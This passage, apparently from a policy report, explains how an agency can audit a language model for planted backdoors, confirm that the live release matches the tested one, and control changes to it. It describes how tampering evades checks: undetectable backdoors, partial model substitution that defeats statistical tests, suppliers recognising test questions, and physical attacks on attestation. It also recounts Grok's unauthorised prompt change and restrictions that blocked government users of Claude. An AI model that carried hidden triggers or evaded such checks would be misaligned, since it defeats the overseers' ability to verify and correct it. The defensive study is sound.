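| Khilar | Weights, base model, clean versions | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test |

The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because a method with a true false-alarm rate of about 20% could still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models. At that rate, an agency that scanned ten clean updates a year might have to investigate two of them.

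### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may not solve the whole problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly so that the model approves it. An efficient test, in their sense, is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They proved two results:

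- If auditors can only submit inputs, any classifier could contain such a backdoor, and no efficient test would find even one input on which it differs from the clean version. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures.
- For two simple types of network, no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from an honest one even with all the weights and training data. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, some of which also underlie modern cryptography, are hard to solve.

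The paper concludes that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions, but its white-box proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to some deep networks, where even unlimited computing power would barely help the auditor. Its proof requires a fixed random first layer and other conditions that ordinary language models don't meet. The same paper describes an earlier extension to language models as "far from practical".

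These theorems show that, in general, failing to find a backdoor can't prove a model clean. They don't rule out detecting one in a commercial language model, and auditors have found many planted backdoors.

How well a backdoor can be hidden also depends on how the attacker got in. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that someone who works only through the labels on poisoned examples can't get this kind of protection. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule behind it. But the defender has to obtain those examples first, and the proof doesn't cover detecting that a backdoor exists. An outsider who poisons public data therefore has less protection than a supplier who controls the whole training process. Against a dishonest supplier, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client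 provide the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs currently take far more computing than the training itself.

### Giving auditors access safely

Reasonable concerns about confidentiality don't justify limiting auditors to outputs. Suppliers worry that auditors will leak their weights and trade secrets, and the agency has to protect the claimants whose records appear in test cases.

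Auditors can search the training data at the supplier's premises, on a machine that prevents copying. They should choose the searches and samples themselves, because a supplier that runs the searches for them could leave out a crucial file. They should also check the dataset hashes against the inventory and interview staff without managers present.

Auditors need to examine the weights on a machine with no internet connection and enough computing power to record activations. They can send their results out through a slow, monitored link. At one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days to copy, which gives guards time to notice. The supplier may check outgoing files for weights and trade secrets, but it should not be able to edit the findings.

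The auditors' test cases also need protection from the supplier. The cases should arrive encrypted and be readable only on a machine that the auditors control. The auditors should save their own copy of any logs containing the cases elsewhere, then erase the logs from the machine. If the supplier administers the machine, the auditors should treat the cases as used.

A model under test can also do damage, as the Hugging Face breach showed. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), Australian government guidance on testing AI for cyber security work, recommends limited permissions, short-lived credentials and rehearsed emergency shutdowns. It warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. A claims model with no tools needs less containment, but one that can open case files or send email should have access only to invented files and a fake mail server during the audit.

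Finally, the agency should test the auditors. A separate team could plant a harmless behaviour in each of ten copies of the model, leave ten other copies unaltered, and give the auditors all 20 without labels. If the auditors find all ten behaviours, their detection rate for behaviours of that kind is probably at least 74%. The altered copies must stay on the isolated machine until the agency deletes them, because the agency would be tampering with its own live system if one reached it.

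### What an auditor may sign

An auditor cannot justifiably certify that a model has no hidden behaviour, whatever their level of access. Each row of this table includes the access in the rows above it and can support a higher assurance level if the auditor used that access well.

| Access | The auditor may sign that | The auditor may not sign that |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Failures on claims like those tested are probably rarer than a stated rate | The model has no rare trigger or secret loyalty |
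| Output scores for this version and the last | The comparison found no unexplained change on the texts used | The last version was sound |
| Weights and activations | Named tools found nothing unexplained, with their detection and false-alarm rates on test copies of this model | No backdoor exists |
| Training data and records | Searches for listed people, organisations and subjects found no unexplained pattern | The supplier disclosed all the data |
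| Supervision of the whole training run | The supplier made these weights from this data with this code | The data contained no poison that the auditor failed to recognise |

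## Verify that the running system is the one tested

Audit findings apply only to the release the auditor examined. The injured man's claim goes to a live server, where someone could have swapped a file, loaded last year's system prompt or connected a different model. Honest changes can also invalidate the findings. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. An agency can apply that rule only if it can tell whether the live release is still the one tested.

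### From the laboratory to the live server

| Step | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash every part of the tested release and list the hashes in a manifest | Whether a file checked later is identical to the tested one | Whether the tested file was sound |
| Sign the manifest | The holder of a particular key approved exactly this set of files | Whether that person was honest, or a thief had the key |
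| Recalculate the hashes just before loading | The files on the server matched at that moment | Whether someone had altered the program that checked them |
| Obtain attestation from the server's hardware | Genuine hardware loaded particular software, including the checking program | Anything the hardware doesn't measure, and attacks on the hardware itself |
| Compare the results with the list of approved releases | The agency still permits this release | Whether it should |
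| Repeat on every server during operation | The earlier results still held at each check | What happened between checks |

One signature should cover the whole manifest. If the agency signed each file separately, an administrator could pair the current weights with a system prompt from an older release, and both signatures would be valid although nobody had tested the two together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing the whole manifest at once. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, has used this format since March 2025 to sign all its own models in its public catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

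The example agency's manifest would list every fixed file in the release, including the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes. Claimants' records change all day, so no fixed hash can cover them. The manifest can instead record which database the software reads, the exact query it sends and the permissions of the account it uses.

A valid signature can show who approved a file, but not that the file is harmless. The agency has to check whose signature it is, because an attacker can sign his own file with his own key. IBM, which still calls its model signing experimental, tells users to confirm that a named IBM identity signed the files. The agency also has to check its current list of approved releases, because a release it withdrew after finding a fault still has a genuine signature.

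*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. It also recommends verifying the signature immediately before the server loads the model into memory. If the agency checks only when it downloads the files, an intruder may have months to change them on disk.

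### What attestation adds

An altered server could skip the hash check and report that everything matched. Attestation makes this harder because the report comes from the hardware. As the server starts, its processor hashes the software it loads and signs these hashes, called measurements, with a key that depends on a secret inside the chip. NVIDIA extended this kind of protection to AI chips with its Hopper generation (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*).

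Following NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, a check of the AI chip goes roughly like this:

1. The agency sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. Software on the server collects signed measurements from the chip, together with the nonce.
3. A verifier fetches NVIDIA's signed reference values and confirms that nobody has revoked the certificate behind them.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values and returns a result.

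The nonce stops an attacker from replaying a report saved when the server was clean. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in the result, including the versions of the driver and firmware (the chip's built-in software), whether the measurements matched, and whether the nonce matched.

None of those fields identifies the model. The reference values come from NVIDIA's builds of the driver and firmware, so the chip would pass attestation whether it was running the approved weights or a poisoned copy. Passing therefore doesn't confirm that a claims-sorting system is working as it should, although NVIDIA describes attestation as confirming that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended".

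To verify the model, the agency also needs attestation from the server's main processor, set up to measure the operating system and the program that loads the model. If that program loads only releases that match the signed manifest, and the measurements show that nobody has altered the program, the agency has good evidence that the weights match the manifest. In Intel's design, Intel's verifier checks the processor and NVIDIA's checks the AI chip. The agency should require both results and confirm that they come from the same server.

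The agency can also encrypt the weights and release the key only to a server that passes both checks, as NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes. An altered server then can't read the approved model, but it could still run a different one. The agency must therefore also make sure that claims reach only servers that have passed. The usual method is to include the server's public encryption key in the attestation report and encrypt each claim with that key. Without this step, someone could show the agency a clean server while an altered one handled the claims.

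These protections don't have to slow the system much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one NVIDIA chip with and without them. The protections reduced throughput by 15% when the chip handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy agency would use it.

The agency has to check every server repeatedly. If an intruder alters one of 20 servers, that server still handles about 1,000 claims a day. Even a fresh report describes what the hardware measured when the software loaded, so it may miss a later change in memory. Restarting servers at unpredictable times and measuring them again limits how long such a change can last.

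### Where attestation can fail

Attestation lets an agency trust the chip manufacturer instead of whoever runs the server. The agency then depends on the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). An agency can run NVIDIA's verification software itself instead of using the company's online service, but the reference values still come from NVIDIA.

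Physical access is the most serious known weakness. In 2025, several university teams showed that someone who could open a server and attach inexpensive equipment could defeat protections in recent Intel and AMD processors. In some cases, the teams extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an altered server can produce a report that looks genuine. The manufacturers mostly treat these physical attacks as outside what the protections were designed to stop.

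Attestation is therefore much better evidence against tampering by a remote intruder than by a dishonest data-centre operator. The agency should keep its servers in locked racks, record who opens them, and reject reports from hardware with outdated firmware or revoked keys. For the military targeting aid, it should also plan for an enemy capturing a machine and having plenty of time to study it.

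### Public logs of approved software

Attestation shows the agency that a server's software matches an approved list, but whoever keeps the list could secretly add a special version. A public log prevents that secrecy. The operator can add entries to the log but can't remove any without outsiders noticing.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, combines such a log with attestation. Apple logs the measurements of each production release and publishes the software so researchers can inspect it. A user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attestation matches a log entry. Apple built the system to protect privacy, but the same design would stop a supplier from quietly running different software for one agency. It wouldn't show that the logged software is harmless.

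A log can also reveal that someone has stolen an agency's signing identity. Sigstore, a free signing service that the model-signing format supports, records signing events in a public log, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. An agency that watches the log would notice a signature in its name that it didn't make. A log helps only if everyone sees the same one, so several outside organisations should keep copies and compare them. A defence agency that can't reveal its release dates could give copies of its log to its auditor and a legislative watchdog instead.

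### Hosted models that the agency cannot inspect

Most suppliers of hosted models don't offer attestation that covers the weights. An agency can still compare the service's answers with those of a reference copy. Asking the service which model it is doesn't help. Cai and colleagues got models to give false names by changing only the system prompt.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, offer a statistical method. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the service and from the reference copy, and counts how many positions in each pair of answers contain the same token. Call the average count *S*. The distance between the two sources is then

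*D* = *S*(service, service) + *S*(reference, reference) − 2 × *S*(service, reference)

If two answers from the same source share 30 tokens on average, but answers from different sources share only 26, the distance is 30 + 30 − (2 × 26) = 8. For identical models, the distance should be close to zero. To allow for chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often the shuffled distance is as large as the real one.

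With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for altered models, such as compressed or watermarked ones. It also detected a change closer to tampering, a single round of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, more than half the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Compression to save money, watermarking or a software error could cause such differences, so the result doesn't show that the 11 services were committing fraud.

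A supplier can evade such tests by using a substitute model only some of the time. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the answers came from a compressed version of the model, the test did no better than chance. A supplier could also recognise known test questions and send them to the real model.

TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) is better at detecting partial substitution. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it, adjusts for settings that honest suppliers vary, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. Each audit took a few minutes of computing and cost less than 16 cents in service charges. But in one condition, where the substitute was the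 previous version of the same model, it never detected a 10% substitution and detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

Both methods work best with the advertised model's weights. For closed models, *KBF* (2026) describes using the developer's official service as the reference for checking a reseller. This method detected all 155 substitutions tried and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons without a substitution, although 16 is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%. It would not detect changes made by the developer, because the reference would contain them too.

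Resellers need checking. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 models sold through unofficial services, and 11 failed an identity check. One Google model answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through the resellers. An agency probably wouldn't use such a service knowingly, but a contractor trying to cut costs might. Zhang and colleagues also note that passing a check once doesn't show what the service will run later.

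Most of this research concerns suppliers who secretly substitute a cheaper model, and that substitution changes many answers. A tampered copy can misdirect one claim in a thousand and leave the rest almost unchanged, so the agency needs a more exact comparison to detect it.

### Reproducible outputs

If the system is deterministic, an unaltered live version will always match the reference copy's output for the same input, so a single mismatch shows that something differs. Suppose a substitute gives a different output on 2% of prompts. Testing 200 random prompts would detect it with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

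Random variation weakens the test considerably. Suppose genuine copies of the system disagree on 1% of prompts. The agency would then expect two mismatches in 200 prompts from a genuine copy and about six from the substitute. Raising the alarm at six or more mismatches would keep the false alarm rate below 2% but catch the substitute only about 55% of the time.

Language models can give different outputs for the same input even with the randomness in their settings turned off, mainly because servers process requests together in batches of varying size. The batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. Computers round the results of additions, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ very slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). The programmer Simon Willison quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that server load, and therefore batch size, varies unpredictably. The same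 claim could get slightly different numbers at noon and at midnight. When two tokens are nearly tied, this small difference can change which one the model chooses and everything it writes afterwards.

In one experiment by that company, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different outputs. In 2025 it released versions of the main operations whose results don't depend on batch size, and 1,000 runs on a smaller model then produced identical outputs. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the first version had an overhead of about 61.5%, which developers of the serving software SGLang later cut to about 34%.

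Later work has further reduced the slowdown from exact reproducibility, at least in some systems. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing exact reproducibility could cut a whole batch's throughput by 56%, and proposes applying the slower method only to requests that need it. *CoRun* (2026) describes keeping batches the same shape, which avoids the slower versions of most operations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports reproducible operations with minimal overhead.

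A setting labelled "deterministic" may still not be reliable. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the exact scores that two popular serving programs produced under different conditions. Three of the four deterministic configurations matched every time on one Llama model, but all four had mismatches in every type of test on a Gemma model. The researchers' own software, whose design they verified mathematically, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. When most of the work was generating text, it was faster than one serving program's deterministic mode but slower than the other's. The agency should therefore test reproducibility on its own model and hardware. Small differences in scores may not change the category the model assigns, but the agency needs to know how often they do.

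When exact matching isn't practical, the agency can replay answers token by token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives the reference copy the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, and compares the token that copy would have chosen with the one the service returned. More than 98% of tokens matched between honest copies, and the method identified heavily compressed models almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

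For the claims system, averaging over all tokens could hide a change to the one that matters. If someone changes only the category in a 50-token answer, 2% of the tokens differ, about as many as honest variation might produce. Karvonen and colleagues' score helps because it also measures how much higher the reference copy rated its own token than the live system's. If the two ratings are close, the mismatch is probably due to rounding. If the reference copy rated ordinary review much higher but the live system chose fast approval, the mismatch needs investigation even if every other token matches.

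### Replaying real claims

Random test prompts almost never expose a very rare difference. If a substitute differs on one prompt in a million, 200 random prompts have a 0.02% chance of revealing it. Replaying real claims works much better, because the attacker has to use the trigger in a real claim to gain anything from it.

Suppose a fraud ring puts its trigger into 500 of the 140,000 claims that arrive in a week, and the agency replays a random 1% of that week's claims on its reference copy. The chance that the sample misses all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. That sample is only 200 claims a day. The agency should choose the claims after the live system has answered them, so that a dishonest operator can't send just those claims to the clean model. It also has to save the exact input, including the records and rules that the software fetched, because a record that changed overnight could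 produce a false alarm.

This method finds only differences from the tested release, not a backdoor that was already in it.

If a supplier won't give the agency the weights, an independent auditor could keep the reference copy on a locked machine at the supplier's premises and replay the sample there. Without that arrangement, the agency can save the service's answers on the day it approves the release and ask the same questions again later. It should prepare a large set and repeat each question only once. Asking 200 a day for six months would take about 36,000 questions, fewer than the number of claims in two days. A supplier that kept the original questions could still recognise them when they were repeated.

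### The cost of cryptographic proof

A supplier could in principle prove that each answer came from a specific model. It first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights as a hash fixes a file. For each answer, it then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model gave that answer to that input without revealing the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds, without trusting a chip maker, but that producing it takes a lot of computation. Reported proving times for the systems they list range from about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, but the models and hardware differ too much to rank the systems fairly.

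An early system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. If each claim took that long, the agency would need about 186 chips running around the clock. Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports a proving time per parameter and token 40 to 64 times lower, partly because of faster hardware. At that rate, a 2,000-token claim on a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 31 to 48 seconds. The agency would then need about 7 to 11 chips and, at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, would pay roughly 3 to 4 cents a claim.

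That is affordable, but Sable doesn't hide the weights, so it suits an agency that already has them better than a supplier that wants to protect them. FlashProve does hide them, but Song puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to read the same input. The cost and delay would be much greater for the largest commercial models. Song also points out that full proofs generally cover a simplified, whole-number version of the model, whose answers can differ from those of the model in service. The agency would therefore have to test and run the simplified version.

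Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but it relies on assumptions about how different models' internal computations differ. Song's system checks random samples of the real computation. With its default settings, it can accept an answer even if the supplier has replaced almost half the tokens, and Song explicitly excludes detecting small changes to the output from its goals. The system may still catch a supplier using a cheaper model, but a claim's category may be a single token, and someone who changed only that token would pass the check.

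An agency that has the weights can replay a sample of claims, which is simpler and takes less computation than proving them. Proofs could become worthwhile for hosted models whose suppliers refuse both to provide attestation and to let an outside party hold a reference copy.

### Choosing how to deploy the model

A government cloud is a set of data centres that a commercial company reserves for public bodies. The middle column below applies if the agency rents machines there and loads the model's weights itself. The last column applies if the agency only sends requests to a model that the supplier runs there.

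| | Self-hosted | Government cloud | Ordinary hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash the weights | The agency can | The agency can, on machines the cloud company controls | Only the supplier can |
| Verify the manifest on loading | Yes | Yes | Only the supplier can |
| Obtain attestation | Yes, with suitable hardware | If the cloud company offers it | Rarely, and it must cover the model as well as the chip |
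| Compare with a reference copy | Exactly, if outputs are reproducible | Exactly, if outputs are reproducible | Usually by statistics, unless an auditor holds a copy |
| Who could most easily evade the checks | Agency staff with physical access | Cloud staff with physical access | The supplier |
| What an auditor may sign | The approved release was on each server at the times checked | The same, if attestation covers the loading program and the hardware is secure | The answers tested showed no difference larger than a stated size |

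## Control who can change the system

An agency that can prove which release is running still has to control how a new one replaces it, because file checks can't catch an alteration that someone has managed to get approved. The agency should guard the prompt, the filters and the guidance documents closely, as well as the weights, rather than treat them as routine text that any competent employee may edit.

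### The altered prompt in Grok

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said publicly that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's existing review process for prompt changes.

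Nobody had changed the weights, so any test results xAI had would still have been accurate for the model, but not for the service people were using.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did publish prompts, which lets outsiders compare versions. Its record on the other two promises is less encouraging. On 7 July 2025 a software update restored old instructions, including one not to worry about offending people, and Grok then praised Hitler. xAI blamed code upstream of the bot, not the language model, and said the update had been live for 16 hours. The example agency would handle about 13,000 claims in that time.

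xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised. A rule that covers only edits to the prompt file might never have applied to it, since the instructions came in through the software. There is no public audit of the review rule or the monitoring team, so outsiders can't tell how well either works now.

### A procedure for every change

The procedure should cover anything that can alter a decision, whichever file it is in. At the example agency it would have seven steps:

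1. **Request.** The person who wants the change submits the exact text or files before and after, the reason, and the effect on decisions that they expect.
2. **Separate review.** Someone who didn't write the change reads every difference and checks that the request mentions all of them.
3. **Retesting.** Testers run the tests that match what the change could affect.
4. **Approval.** Two people approve it. Neither made the request, and they report to different managers.
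5. **Signing.** Each approver signs the new release's manifest with their own key, and the servers refuse to load a release that lacks either signature.
6. **Staged introduction.** The new release handles a small share of claims before it handles them all.
7. **Preservation.** The agency keeps the previous release complete and ready to load, with its own prompt, settings and software.

The servers have to enforce the fifth step because a written rule is easy to ignore in the middle of the night. Two managers may both give in to a minister, so one approver should be someone the minister can't easily dismiss, such as an official in the inspector general's office.

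Predicting how a change will affect decisions is useful even when everyone involved is authorized to make it. If ICE had followed this procedure in 2017, someone would have had to write that the risk tool would never again recommend release, and a lawyer could have objected before the change took effect. An official can write a vague or false prediction, but it will not match the later figures.

The amount of retesting should depend on what a change could do, not on how many lines it alters.

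| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New weights | The full evaluation, including a comparison with the previous version |
| System prompt | Ordinary and matched cases, run with the old prompt and the new one |
| Settings, such as the threshold for human review | A count of the claims that would take a different route, and a reading of a sample |
| Benefit rules and guidance documents | Claims that the altered rule should affect, claims that it shouldn't, and a search for text that works as an instruction |
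| Tools | A trial with invented files on an isolated machine, and a check of the new permissions |
| Safety filters | Inputs that the old filter blocked, and harmless inputs that it let through |
| Software that runs the model | A replay of saved claims, with every difference explained |

A small edit can have a large effect. Suppose that lowering the threshold for skipping human review from 0.95 to 0.90 raises the share of claims that skip it from 30% to 45%. Changing that one number would then let 3,000 more claims a day through without a caseworker's review.

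Claimants' records change too often to go through this procedure, but any change to who can edit those records, or to the query that fetches them, should go through it.

In the staged introduction, the new release first sorts a day's claims alongside the old one, which still makes the decisions. Suppose an edit meant to clarify the housing rules moves 150 claims to a different category, and 40 of them have nothing to do with housing. Rewording a prompt will usually change the category of a few borderline cases, so the 40 don't prove tampering, but someone should check whether the same people keep benefiting.

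The new release then handles a random 1% of live claims for five days, or 1,000 claims in total. A fault that misdirects one claim in a hundred would affect about ten people in that time, compared with 200 a day at full scale. A fault that misdirects one in a thousand has a 37% chance of affecting none of the 1,000, so it could easily pass this stage undetected. Staging offers almost no protection against a backdoor if the attacker waits to trigger it until the release is fully deployed.

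### Emergency changes

Some changes are too urgent to go through seven steps. For example, a filter may start blocking every claim written in Polish, or a fraud ring may find wording that gets fast approval. If an agency has no emergency procedure, its staff will improvise one, probably using a shared administrator password.

The safest emergency actions reduce what the model can do. The agency can approve a short list of these in advance, such as returning to the previous release, disconnecting a tool or sending all claims to caseworkers, and let one duty officer take any of them. The officer should be able to reload only releases the agency still approves, since an attacker may want to bring back a version with a known weakness.

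Any change that adds or rewrites instructions should still require two people, even at night. They can skip the full retest, but they must read the exact change and should run at least a few hundred matched cases. The change should expire automatically, say after 72 hours, unless it has gone through the normal procedure by then, because temporary fixes otherwise tend to become permanent.

Within two working days, someone who took no part in the emergency should compare the actual change with what staff said they had changed, complete the missing tests and look at the decisions made in the meantime. The example system sorts 60,000 claims in 72 hours. The agency can rerun them all on the release it eventually approves and send any that come out differently to a caseworker. It should also count its emergencies, because a rise from one a quarter to one a week probably means staff are using the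 emergency route to avoid review.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

None of this binds the supplier. In two 2026 lawsuits between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, one issue was whether a supplier could alter a model after delivering it. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, formally declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

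The department's reasons came largely from a four-page memo by an under secretary, Emil Michael. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable the model or alter its behaviour during military operations. He also wrote that Claude could degrade as the company introduced new data, and that the department would be running a black box with possible "hidden biases or backdoors". He added that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active operations.

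Anthropic answered with evidence that the department did not rebut:

- The company only provides the model. Once the model is deployed on the department's systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts, and can't access, alter or shut down the model.
- A deployed model is static and does not change on its own.
- Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.
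- Cloud companies and the department test each new model before use, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests.

The department then changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually described the threat as "model poisoning" and said real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

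On 27 August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She noted the government's concession that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also observed that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection, and saw no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic would.

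Lin also noted that the department's record did not explain why testing before deployment would fail to find hidden biases. The department could have given a good explanation, which is that auditors in published experiments have repeatedly missed behaviours that researchers planted. But that explanation would have applied to every supplier, including whichever one replaced Anthropic.

### Two statutes and two results

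The second designation went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress gave that court sole authority to review it. The two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, data extraction, other manipulation |
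| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies use |
| Result | District court set the designation aside | Appeals court upheld it, 2 to 1 |

Lin read the first law as aimed at covert acts, not an open dispute over contract terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that law but held that the second law is broader and requires no bad motive. The second law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

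In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The district court had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to resolve the problem. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Anthropic argued that it has no kill switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't use systems that "remain trapped in amber".

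Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts because it appears beside words such as "sabotage". In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Commentators have argued for both positions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the department, argued that the August order gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different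 threats.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November. That day, Morse judged that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In California, the government had appealed against Lin's earlier, temporary injunction, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

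Auditors need to distinguish restrictions the supplier disclosed from those it did not. A disclosed refusal is not tampering, even if it is inconvenient, and the agency can usually find it by submitting the tasks it needs done. An undisclosed refusal that appears only during certain operations would be a backdoor. The government's lawyers raised that possibility, saying that Anthropic could "surreptitiously" alter the model in advance, but Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that it would.

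### Frozen releases grow old

Anthropic's evidence and the majority's reply are compatible. An agency that holds the weights, blocks outside connections and keeps checking the files can be fairly sure that nobody is altering the model remotely. That assurance ends with the next version, when the agency has to trust the supplier or test again.

The agency can put off the next version, but not forever, because the world changes while the weights stay the same. Legislators amend the benefit rules, claimants send new kinds of document, fraud rings learn which phrases work, and researchers publish weaknesses in the surrounding software. How quickly this matters depends on the use. The majority's point about amber is strong for a targeting aid, because an enemy adapts to it. It is much weaker for sorting benefit claims, where the agency could probably keep the same weights for a year or two if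 it updated the rules and software around them.

Skipping versions also saves money. If the supplier issues new weights every three months and the agency adopts only every fourth version, the agency pays for one $300,000 evaluation a year instead of four, and a dishonest supplier gets only one chance a year to tamper with the system. But more will have changed between the two versions the auditors compare, so a suspicious difference is harder to pick out.

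### Contract terms on updates

A supplier has little reason to offer these protections after the sale, so the agency should put them in the original contract. The periods below are suggestions for a system that needs strict checks.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Notice | The supplier gives 60 days' written notice of any change to weights, prompts, filters, settings or software, and lists every difference |
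| Refusal | The agency may decline new weights and keep the current version for at least 18 months, with security fixes to the software delivered separately |
| Access | Supplier staff hold no credentials for the live system, and auditors may examine the old and new versions and the records of the training in between |
| Retesting | No version goes live until the agency has finished its own tests, and the supplier pays for a repeat if the version fails |
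| Restrictions | The supplier discloses every use that it forbids and every kind of task that it has deliberately trained the model to refuse |
| Withdrawal | Either side gives six months' notice, the agency may run its copy until then, and the supplier helps with the move |

The term on restrictions is the hardest to satisfy in full. According to the D.C. Circuit opinion, Anthropic trains Claude on general principles, such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Nobody can list in advance every refusal that such principles will produce. The supplier can still disclose the categories of refusal it intended and the refusals it saw in testing. The agency then has to test with its own tasks to find the rest.

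Suppliers of hosted models will resist the right of refusal, because keeping an old version running for one customer ties up expensive hardware. The agency can offer to pay for that, or accept an end date known from the start. It should not accept a service whose model can change while its name stays the same.

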